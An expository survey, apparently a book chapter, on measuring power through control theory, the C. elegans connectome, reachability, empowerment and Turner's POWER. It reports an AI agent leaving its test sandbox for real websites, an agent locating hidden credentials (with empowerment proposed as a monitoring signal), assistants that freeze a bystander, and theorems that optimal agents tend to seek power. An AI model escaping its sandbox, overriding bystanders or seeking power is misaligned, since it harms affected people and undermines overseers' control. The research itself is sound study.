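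OpenAI showed in 2023 how far formal power can differ from actual power. Its board had the right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The employees had no vote on the dismissal, so a voting index would have given them no power over it. But hundreds of them had threatened to move to Microsoft, and the company could not easily replace them.

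Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on certain matters and can also leave. It is hard to use both powers together because, as Rijo reports, employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor. An employee who carried out a threat like the one at OpenAI would therefore lose the vote, though this might not deter them much, since the stock has no economic value.

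## Steering a worm's nervous system: reachability as power

An owner at the top of a chain of companies uses votes at one company to decide what happens at the next. Control engineers study similar indirect influence in physical systems. Their basic question is which states an actor can bring a system to through the inputs it controls. The answer depends on how the system works, not on what the actor wants, so it describes a kind of a priori power.

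### Can the inputs reach every state?

The simplest model describes a system at time t by a list of numbers x(t), such as the activity of each neuron. The next state is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The table A lists how each part of the system affects itself and the others from one step to the next. The actor chooses the inputs u(t), and B shows which parts those inputs act on.

Take a system with two parts, where the actor can push only the first. Each part keeps half its value from one step to the next, and x<sub>1</sub> feeds x<sub>2</sub> with strength ε:

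- x<sub>1</sub>(t+1) = 0.5x<sub>1</sub>(t) + u(t)
- x<sub>2</sub>(t+1) = 0.5x<sub>2</sub>(t) + εx<sub>1</sub>(t)

If both parts start at zero, then after two steps x<sub>1</sub> is 0.5u(0) + u(1) and x<sub>2</sub> is εu(0). Unless ε is zero, the actor can set x<sub>2</sub> to any value with the first input and x<sub>1</sub> to any value with the second, so engineers call the system controllable.

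Rudolf Kalman's rank test does the same for a system with n parts. It sets side by side the effects of an input after one step, two steps and so on:

C = [B, AB, A²B, …, A<sup>n−1</sup>B]

The system is controllable exactly when C has rank n, which means that C has n columns none of which is a linear combination of the others. In the example, the columns are (1, 0) and (0.5, ε), so the rank is 2 unless ε is zero.

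The test gives the same answer whether ε is 1 or one millionth. To measure difficulty, engineers add up the squares of the inputs, a total they call control energy. The least energy that takes the system from zero to a target x<sub>f</sub> in T steps is x<sub>f</sub><sup>⊤</sup>W<sup>−1</sup>x<sub>f</sub>, where W is the controllability Gramian:

W = Σ<sub>τ=0</sub><sup>T−1</sup> A<sup>τ</sup>BB<sup>⊤</sup>(A<sup>⊤</sup>)<sup>τ</sup>

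The symbol ⊤ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. W adds up how strongly an input at each earlier step still affects the final state in each direction.

In the example, moving x<sub>1</sub> alone by one unit in two steps takes an energy of 1, and moving x<sub>2</sub> alone by one unit takes 1.25/ε². With ε = 0.1, the actor has to push x<sub>1</sub> by 10 and then by −5 to cancel what is left of the first push, which takes 10² + 5² = 125. Allowing more steps reduces this energy, but never below about 42.

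Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, describe several ways to turn the Gramian into a single score. For the two-part system with two steps, and targets one unit from zero, three of them give:

| Score | Formula | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the hardest target | 1 / smallest eigenvalue of W | 1.6 | 125 |
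| Average cost over random targets | (sum of the diagonal of W<sup>−1</sup>) / n | 1.1 | 63 |
| Area of the states within reach at a cost of 1 | π√(det W) | 3.14 | 0.31 |

Pasqualetti and his co-authors use the target state that is hardest to reach. An average over targets suits an actor whose goals could be anything, but it can hide a state that is nearly unreachable. The same matrix also helps determine empowerment in noisy linear systems, and some AI researchers penalise agents for making states harder to reach.

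### The fewest nodes to push

Kalman's test is hard to apply to a large network. Researchers seldom know the strength of every link, and a network of N nodes has 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 possible sets of input nodes to test. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, avoided both problems with a method that needs only the pattern of links. It relies on a 1974 theorem that if some choice of nonzero link strengths makes a network controllable, almost every choice does.

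The method picks as many links as possible, subject to the rule that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Mathematicians call this a maximum matching. Each node that no chosen link points to needs an input of its own, and Liu and his co-authors call it a driver node. (If there are none, the network still needs one input.)

In a chain of four nodes, the matching can include every link, so only the first node needs an input. In a star where one node points to three others, the matching can include only one link, so the centre and two of the outer nodes need inputs. The centre sends the same signal along all its links, so the three outer nodes would always move in fixed proportion to one another without inputs to two of them.

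Liu and his co-authors applied the method to 37 networks, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Share that are driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger data set) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership among US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

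In two kinds of artificial network, driver nodes were most common among the nodes with few links. In the real networks, driver nodes had on average fewer links than other nodes or about as many. The researchers had expected hubs, the nodes with the most links, to be essential for control. A hub with many incoming links will probably have one of them in the matching, in which case it needs no input. A hub with many outgoing links can match only one of its targets, so the others may need inputs.

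This does not show that hubs lack power. An outsider has to push a driver node because nothing inside the network can move it independently, and the outer nodes of the star influence no other node. The share of driver nodes measures how hard a network is to steer from outside. The list of driver nodes also depends on which maximum matching is used. Any two of the star's outer nodes can serve as drivers, and *Structure controllability of complex network based on preferential matching* (2013) found that some networks have minimum driver sets made up mainly of nodes with a medium or high number of links.

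The driver count treats each owner as a node that sends the same signal along all its links. A network of one owner linked to 100 companies therefore has 100 driver nodes, even though a real owner can vote differently at each company. This is also why the figure for US corporations seems to conflict with the finding that 737 holders had 80% of the control over transnational companies. The voting models are more realistic for shareholdings.

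### Removing neurons one at a time

The model fits a nervous system better, because a neuron sends much the same signal to all the cells it connects to. *C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, and biologists have mapped nearly all of its wiring. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) used this map to predict which neurons the worm needs in order to move after a gentle touch. Their network had 279 neurons and 95 muscles, with the touch-sensing neurons as inputs and the muscles as targets.

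In the intact worm, the inputs could control 89 of the 95 muscles independently. Yan and his co-authors then deleted each of the 103 classes of neurons from the model in turn. Nine deletions lowered the number of controllable muscles. Eight of these classes already had a known role in movement. Seven were motor neurons, which connect directly to muscles, and the eighth, AVA, passes commands to motor neurons. The ninth was PDB, a single neuron that nobody had linked to movement. A second calculation, with the motor neurons as targets, added three classes, all with known roles.

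PDB matters in the model because it is one of five motor neurons that serve a group of seven muscles. Each of the five carries a separate signal, so five of the muscles can move independently. Without PDB, signals still reach all seven muscles, but only four can move independently. Checking only whether signals could reach the muscles would have missed this loss, because touch signals can still reach them when any one class of neurons is removed.

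In the model, the six neurons of the DD class also differed in their effect on control, despite their similar wiring. Near the tail, 13 motor neurons serve a group of 15 muscles, so the worm loses some control without DD04, DD05 or DD06. A second group of 16 muscles has 27 neurons, so the worm can lose DD01, DD02 or DD03 without losing any control.

To test these predictions, the team destroyed single neurons with a laser and tracked how the worms crawled. Control worms underwent a mock operation.

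| Neuron destroyed | Predicted effect on movement | Operated worms | Control worms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Yes | 43 | 35 | Fewer deep turns towards the belly |
| DD02 | No | 52 | 58 | No significant change |
| DD03 | No | 21 | 23 | No significant change |
| DD04 | Yes | 18 | 23 | Less tail movement |
| DD05 | Yes | 48 | 58 | Less tail movement |

The control worms made 81.9% of their deep turns towards the belly, but the worms without PDB made only 63.8%. All five predictions held. Yan and his co-authors gave no results for destroying DD01 or DD06.

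The DD results are the most persuasive, because the model distinguished between neurons that look alike. Its success with known motor neurons is less impressive, since anyone would expect those to affect movement. The model also predicted only that movement would change, not how. For example, the count of muscles doesn't imply that a worm without PDB should turn the wrong way more often. The DD03 test used only 21 worms, so it could have missed a small effect.

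The number of controllable muscles lost by removing a neuron is a poor guide to how much the neuron matters. In *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2020), removing any one of 20 neurons reduces muscle control, and no removal ends control of more than one muscle per neuron removed. But in a simulation of the worm's neurons and body in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025), removing AVA nearly stops movement.

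Removing one neuron at a time also misses neurons that can substitute for each other. Towlson and Barabási tested all 38,781 pairs in the model and found 57, including VA09 and VA10, in which removing either neuron alone doesn't reduce control but removing both does. The standard voting indices avoid this problem by averaging over all groups of the other voters. An index that checked whether each member was pivotal only when everyone else voted yes would have the same problem.

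The wiring map does not show every signal. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated individual neurons and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they are not directly connected to.

### One input for any network

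A more fundamental objection is that the method of Liu and his co-authors assumes a node's activity stays constant when nothing acts on it, unless the data include a link from the node to itself. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* that most real nodes don't behave like this. A neuron without input returns to its resting level, and different neurons do so at different rates.

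Such a return has the same mathematical form as a link from the node to itself. If every node has one, these self-links form a maximum matching that leaves no node without a link pointing to it. One input is then enough for any network, so the 82% for US corporations and the 16.5% for the worm's neurons would each fall to a single input.

This input may need to be connected to many nodes, so *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes the number of independent signals from the number of nodes that receive one. Cowan and his co-authors proved that the signal only has to go to enough nodes that all the others are downstream of them.

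One signal can control several nodes because their values decay at different rates. Suppose the same input acts on two nodes that start at 0, and the first keeps 50% of its value at each step while the second keeps 40%. A push of 10 followed by a push of −4 leaves the first node at 1 and the second at 0. This takes 116 units of energy, measured as the sum of the squared pushes, whereas moving both nodes to 1 takes only 1 unit. If the second node keeps 49%, moving the first node alone takes 12,401 units.

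The worm researchers replied in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (Towlson, Vértes and colleagues, 2018) that the single-input result requires the signal to act on every node, while a touch reaches only a few sensory neurons. This answers only part of the objection, because Cowan and his co-authors also proved the version with fewer connections. The worm predictions depend on a different assumption, that all neurons return to rest at one rate and all muscles at another. If every cell had its own rate, the touch neurons could in principle control every muscle their signals reached, and removing PDB would make no difference. Towlson and her co-authors described that case as unexplored.

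The predictions may have worked because the muscles are so similar that controlling them independently with one signal would take enormous inputs. If so, a model that treats the muscles as identical describes what the worm can do better than one that allows inputs of any size.

### Reachable but unaffordable

The energy needed for control can also become very large in networks without near-identical nodes. Pasqualetti and colleagues give the example of a chain of n nodes in which each node receives half the previous node's value and the actor controls only the first. The chain passes Kalman's test at any length, but reaching the hardest target takes 4<sup>n−1</sup> units of energy, which is 262,144 for ten nodes.

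They also prove a general result for networks in which links work equally in both directions and activity dies away without input. If the number of control nodes stays fixed, the energy needed to reach the hardest target grows at least exponentially with the size of the network. To keep this energy below a limit, the number of control nodes must grow in proportion to the network. In a network of 100 nodes where at most 90% of any pattern of activity survives each step, their formula gives a minimum energy of at least 200 million with one control node. With ten control nodes, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 1.3, although the actual energy needed may be higher.

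Reaching a state is also easier than staying there. In the two-part system with ε = 0.1, the actor can bring x<sub>2</sub> to 1 with x<sub>1</sub> at 0, but x<sub>2</sub> then starts to fall. Keeping it at 1 requires x<sub>1</sub> to stay at 5, which takes an input of 2.5 at every step. Cowan and his co-authors note that an actor can't hold more quantities at freely chosen levels than it has independent inputs.

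### From "can reach" to "can force"

Nothing in these systems resists the actor. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for checking the safety of systems such as aircraft, adds a second input d that belongs to an opponent:

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The opponent may be a real adversary, or a disturbance such as wind that engineers treat as an adversary to be safe. The method works backwards from a target to find the set of states from which one side can force the system into the target, whatever the other side does. According to *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), that side is the actor when the target is desirable and the opponent when the target is a failure.

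Suppose an actor wants to bring a number x down to zero or below within ten steps. At each step, the actor can move x by up to 1 and an opponent can move it by up to 0.6. If the opponent does nothing, the actor can succeed from any starting point up to 10, and with the opponent's help, from any point up to 16. If the opponent resists as much as it can, the actor can force success only from 4 or below, because x falls by only 0.4 per step. If the opponent could also move x by up to 1, the actor could guarantee success only when x was already at zero or below.

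The calculation gives each state a value V, which here is the lowest final x the actor can guarantee. With ten steps left, V = x − 4. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) gives the general form, in which the actor can force the system into the target exactly when V is zero or less. A simple game applies the same idea in a single step, where a winning group is one that can pass a motion whatever the other voters do. Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can do this in an ordinary shareholder vote.

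The outcomes an actor can force also depend on whether it or its opponent can react to the other's choice. Suppose each chooses 1 or −1, and the actor wants the two numbers to add up to zero. The actor can always force this result if it sees the opponent's choice first, but never if the opponent sees the actor's choice first. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses the standard cautious assumption that the opponent can react to the actor's current input but cannot foresee later ones.

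Standard methods calculate V on a grid of possible states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. With 100 grid values for each quantity, a system with three quantities needs a million points and one with six needs a trillion. Such a grid is infeasible for a worm with 279 neurons, although the matching method can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes.

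## Empowerment: from grid mazes to language-model agents

Listing the states an actor can reach leaves out how reliably it can choose among them. Engineers who treat every disturbance as an opponent get a very cautious answer, because a yearly gust of wind then matters as much as a daily one. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure that takes the probabilities into account. They defined it as the most information an agent's actions can carry to its own later observations.

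Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them an option. Empowerment measures such options without reference to what the agent wants. Klyubin and colleagues thought it could apply equally to money in a bank account, status in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

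### The information in a light switch

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. If a state s has probability p(s), the uncertainty about the state, called its entropy, is

H(S) = −Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s) log<sub>2</sub> p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The mutual information between an action A and a later state S is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

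I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch a light on or off. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the light, and seeing the switch removes all of it, so the mutual information between the switch and the light is 1 bit. If the person chooses "on" 90% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.47 bits, although the switch works as well as before. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities could produce, so it doesn't depend on the person's habits. It is 1 bit for a working switch and zero for a disconnected one. If the light does the opposite of the switch's setting 10% of the time, the capacity is 0.53 bits.

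Empowerment applies this to sequences of n actions. From state s it is

E<sub>n</sub>(s) = max I(A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>n</sub>; S<sub>n</sub> | s)

where the maximum is over all probabilities the agent could give to the sequences. The agent never has to act with those probabilities, so empowerment includes power that nobody uses. It is zero when nothing the agent does makes a difference it can perceive. In the original version S<sub>n</sub> is what the agent observes, so a factory owner gets no credit for poisoning a river if no sensor ever reports it. Many later studies use the actual state of the world instead.

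### Counting cells on a grid

Take an agent on a large open grid that can move in four directions or stay put. Without noise, each sequence of moves leads to one cell, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. Two moves give:

| Starting point | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |

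With more moves, the gap in empowerment between the middle and the corner widens towards 2 bits, because an agent can reach about a quarter as many cells from the corner.

The choice of probabilities matters even here. There are 25 sequences of two moves, of which five lead back to the start and only one leads two cells north. If the agent picks all 25 equally often, the mutual information is 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70, it has to make all 13 cells equally likely. The standard way to find the best probabilities is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average result. Without noise, one adjustment is enough. With noise it takes many, and ten moves already allow almost 10 million sequences. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the calculation as requiring too much computation for a robot to carry out while it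 is moving.

Now suppose the agent sometimes slips, so that a random one of the five moves replaces the one it chose. For a single move from the middle, the capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 5 minus the uncertainty about where the agent lands given its chosen move.

| Chance of a slip | Empowerment | Equivalent number of reliable choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 bits | 5 |
| 20% | 1.37 bits | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.55 bits | 1.5 |
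| 100% | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the agent may end up in any of five cells, so a count of possible destinations would not show any of the decline. An agent with two perfectly reliable moves has 1 bit of empowerment, which is more than an agent has with five moves that go astray half the time.

### Bits and control energy

For linear systems, empowerment depends on the same matrix W, the controllability Gramian, that determines control energy. Suppose noise with a bell-curve distribution and variance ν disturbs the final value of each part of the system, and the actor's inputs have an average energy of at most P. The capacity is then

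C = max Σ<sub>i</sub> ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + P<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>i</sub>/ν)

where the λ<sub>i</sub> are the eigenvalues of W, each measuring how easily the inputs move the system in one direction, and the actor divides P into the amounts P<sub>i</sub>. Without a limit on energy, the capacity would be infinite.

In the earlier two-part system, the actor pushes the first part, which feeds the second with strength ε. With two steps, P = 1 and ν = 0.01, the capacity is 5.68 bits when ε = 1 and 3.49 bits when ε = 0.1. In the weaker system, the actor reaches capacity when it puts all its energy into the easy direction and none into the hard one.

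If the noise variance falls to 0.0001, the hard direction becomes worth using, and the capacities are 12.29 and 8.98 bits. The difference of 3.3 bits is the base-2 logarithm of 10, which is also the ratio of the areas the actor can reach with a fixed control effort. With little noise, empowerment is therefore close to a logarithm of the reachable volume. Noise inside the system spreads from part to part just as inputs do, and *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) finds that the information then depends on a ratio of Gramians.

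### Looking before acting

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. This can greatly understate how much control an agent has. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, and a coin toss decides which one works. An agent that must choose a button before the toss has an even chance of lighting the lamp whichever it picks, so it has zero empowerment over the lamp. An agent that sees the toss first can decide whether the lamp lights, so it has 1 bit of empowerment.

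*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) tests a closed-loop version of empowerment, which lets the agent react, on a simulated windy bridge. The bridge is three steps long, with deadly water on both sides, and leads to a large open area. At each step the wind may push the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment drops in the middle of the bridge because a fixed sequence of moves can't correct for the wind, whereas closed-loop empowerment rises all the way across. An agent that always moves towards higher open-loop empowerment therefore never crosses.

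However, their formula can give a positive score to an agent with no power, because it measures how well the agent's actions and its earlier observations together predict the final state. Suppose a coin lands after the first step and stays there, and the agent can only watch. The coin's position after one step predicts its position after two, so the agent scores 1 bit. Tiomkin and his co-authors acknowledge that their version includes the effects of noise, and they describe a variant that would exclude those effects.

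An earlier closed-loop version by Capdepuy (2011) avoids the problem. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives its formula, which adds up the information that actions carry about each new observation, given the observations before it:

I(A → S) = Σ<sub>t</sub> I(A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>t</sub>; S<sub>t</sub> | S<sub>1</sub>, …, S<sub>t−1</sub>)

The spectator scores zero here, because no action carries any information about the coin. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) also reverses the measure, to capture how much information can flow from an agent's observations to its actions. This plasticity limits the power others can have over the agent, since they can't influence an agent that ignores everything it observes.

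### Does the last state tell enough?

Researchers who prefer to measure power by attainable rewards have objected to empowerment's fixed horizon and its focus on the final state. Two small, noise-free examples show the problem.

A traveller at a dock can take a ferry to either of two islands, and the only ferry from each island goes back to the dock. Her empowerment at the dock is 1 bit over an odd number of trips, because she can end up on either island, and zero over an even number, because she always ends up back at the dock. The value keeps alternating as the horizon grows, so it never converges.

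The other example compares two commuters, Ann and Ben, who each take either a coast road or a hill road and end up in one of two car parks. For Ann, each road leads to a different car park, while Ben can reach either car park from either road. Both have two possible positions after one step and two after the second step, so both score 1 bit at either horizon. But Ben can take the coast road and still use whichever car park he prefers, while Ann can use only the car park that road leads to.

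Letting the agent react doesn't help in these cases. Tiomkin and his co-authors prove that their score equals the open-loop one when there is no noise. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses closed-loop capacity over the whole trajectory, meaning every state along the way. Without noise, this capacity is the logarithm of the number of different trajectories the agent can produce. Ann can produce two and Ben four, so Ann now scores 1 bit and Ben scores 2. The traveller's score no longer switches back and forth, but goes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 as the number of trips increases.

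This fixes the comparison of the commuters, but the score still depends on the horizon. The traveller's score now grows without limit as trips are added, so someone still has to decide how many to include. Control over things nobody wants also still counts in full.

### Estimating empowerment from text

A program can list every state of a small grid, but an AI agent that browses the web sees pages of text and may never see exactly the same page twice. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) developed a way to estimate empowerment from records of what such agents saw and did.

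Song and his co-authors measure effective empowerment, which uses the agent's own behaviour instead of the best possible action probabilities. This is the average information that an action carries about a later state, given the current one. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, so the score avoids the traveller's switching between odd and even horizons. Effective empowerment measures the influence an agent exercises, not all the influence it could have, so an agent that always takes the same action in the same state scores zero, however skilful it is. Song and his co-authors gave their agents many different goals, which made the actions vary.

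The method, called EELMA, turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and trains two models to pick out the true later observation among decoys. One model is given only the current observation, and the other is also given the action. The estimate is how much better the second model does. In text versions of a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could calculate the true values, the rank correlation between these and the estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions of each state, EELMA's typical error on the grid was 0.05 bits. Simple counting was off by 0.30 bits because it treated every new wording as a new state.

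The team then compared empowerment with task performance on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, using four models from 2024 and 2025. On three of the four kinds of website, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not finding the right page. With all the websites pooled, the correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

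Two results show that empowerment is a poor guide to a model's skill. In a customer-service test where all the models failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smaller models had higher empowerment scores because they invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, a Qwen model did badly at its tasks but had a high empowerment score. In 40% of its attempts, it had left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit. A high score for an agent that has left its sandbox does seem right, though, if the aim is to measure how much the agent can affect.

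The researchers also tested whether empowerment could show when an agent gains access to something. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hid the username and password on another page. In 182 attempts, a GPT-4o agent with a short memory logged in 137 times. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure is at least 0.09 bits too low, but the gap was still clear. A monitor could look for such jumps without a predefined list of forbidden actions, though it would need some protection against false alarms from agents that merely produce varied errors.

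### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

If empowerment can be estimated, a developer can also train an AI to increase someone else's empowerment. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) did this with an assistant that suggests code while a person types. They reasoned that writing routine, predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write those parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

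To build the training data, they cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a short piece of text) in the original continuation. They kept the longest continuation for which the product of these probabilities stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.50. The running product is 0.95, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

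Uncertainty about a programmer's next choice limits empowerment, because the information that choice carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty. Predictable text therefore has low empowerment, but unpredictable text can too. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. The assistant has learned to recognise predictable text, but it never calculates what the programmer could achieve.

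In tests on 554 programming problems, with another language model simulating the human, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary continuations. Ellis and her colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, comparing their assistant with the same model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
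|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015), but the reason is less certain. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so people may have liked being interrupted less. They accepted about 17 suggestions each from it and about 21 from the other assistant. The simulations included an assistant trained to make equally short suggestions without regard to predictability, but the study with people did not. Preferences and deletions also do not show whether the participants could do more with the assistant's help.

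### A bystander's loss

Empowerment has no fixed total, so an assistant can increase one person's without reducing anyone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how often helping one person does reduce another's empowerment. They generated 400 small grids containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

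| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant was not always worse for the bystander. The assistant that maximised empowerment probably had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way when it could move any box. Being able to freeze the bystander made a large difference only for the assistant that inferred a goal. Yang and her colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them.

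The percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one grid, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it, so the bystander has lost empowerment by this standard, though perhaps none compared with having no assistant. Dahl's measure depends on a baseline in the same way.

Yang and her colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers found no objective way to decide whether the user should count for more than a bystander who never asked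 for the assistant.

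## POWER: average attainable utility and the dispute over power-seeking

Empowerment measures how much an agent can control, whether or not any of it is worth controlling. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do on average if its goal were picked at random. The paper writes this measure as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word. Some researchers expected highly capable AI agents to seek power whatever their goals, while others thought this view attributed human instincts to machines. Turner and his colleagues wanted to state the question in a way that would let them answer it mathematically.

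### Averaging over goals

The POWER of a state s in a Markov decision process is

POWER<sub>D</sub>(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E<sub>R∼D</sub>[V\*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

- R is a reward function, which gives every state a reward. It stands for one possible goal.
- D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E is the average over that distribution.
- V\*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward the agent could collect from s onwards if its goal were R. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards.
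- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect.
- The remaining rewards have weights of γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into an average reward per step.

In the simplest case, the agent moves to one of k final states and stays there. Each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent goes to the best state, so its POWER is the expected maximum of k such numbers. All k lie below x with probability x<sup>k</sup>, which makes the expected maximum

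∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − x<sup>k</sup>) dx = k/(k + 1)

One final state gives a POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and ten give 0.91. Each additional final state adds less than the one before.

POWER also has sensible values in the two cases that caused trouble for empowerment. For the traveller choosing between two islands, it is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which tends to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. It also differs between the two commuters. If they stay in the car park once they arrive and γ is 0.5, POWER is 0.667 for Ben, who can combine either road with either car park, and 0.617 for Ann.

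### A good place to be stuck

An agent with only one final state has nothing to choose, yet its POWER is 1/2. POWER is an average of rewards, so it rises when the rewards are higher, even if the agent has no influence over them. Suppose one agent is stuck in a place that is always worth 0.9, while another can pick any of five places, each worth a random amount between 0 and 0.5. The first agent has a POWER of 0.9 and the second has only 0.42. Turner and colleagues mention an extreme case in which D rewards only being shut down, which gives the shutdown state the highest possible POWER.

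Barry would have called this luck. One way to remove it would be to subtract what the agent could expect from choosing at random. The agent stuck in the good place would then score zero and the other 0.17. But the second figure would still depend on D, because a free choice adds little if the options have similar rewards.

POWER can also give an agent credit for knowledge it lacks. An optimal policy would buy the winning lottery ticket, but a buyer who doesn't know which ticket will win doesn't have the power to win. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can enter one of two rooms. The left room leads to two final states, both easy to find. The right room leads to three, but two of these can each be reached only by one exact action out of an astronomically large number. The agent scores 2/3 in the left room whether or not it has found those actions. In the right room, it scores 3/4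 with full knowledge but 1/2 if it hasn't found them. For such cases, they offer a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

### Why more options suit most goals

The main theorem does not require a choice of D because it counts permutations of reward functions. A permutation keeps the same rewards but assigns them to different states.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to a final state A, and the right path leads to a choice between B and C. Only these three states have rewards, which are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Two of the six possible orders put the 3 on A and the other four put it on B or C, so going right is best in those four.

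The general theorem describes each possible future by how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. It needs two conditions:

- The futures after one action contain a copy of the futures after the other. This means that swapping some pairs of states turns every future on the smaller side into a future on the larger side. At the fork, swapping A and B does this.
- The agent can't reach the states on either side except through these two actions.

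Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations make the larger side optimal as make the smaller side optimal.

To see why, take a reward function that makes left better than right, and swap the rewards of A and B. The right path now has the reward that made left better, and the left path has only a reward that was previously on the right, so right is now better. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so each function that makes left better becomes a different function that makes right better. At least as many functions therefore make right better as make left better. A similar argument shows that a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer, for at least half of the permutations of D on which the two differ.

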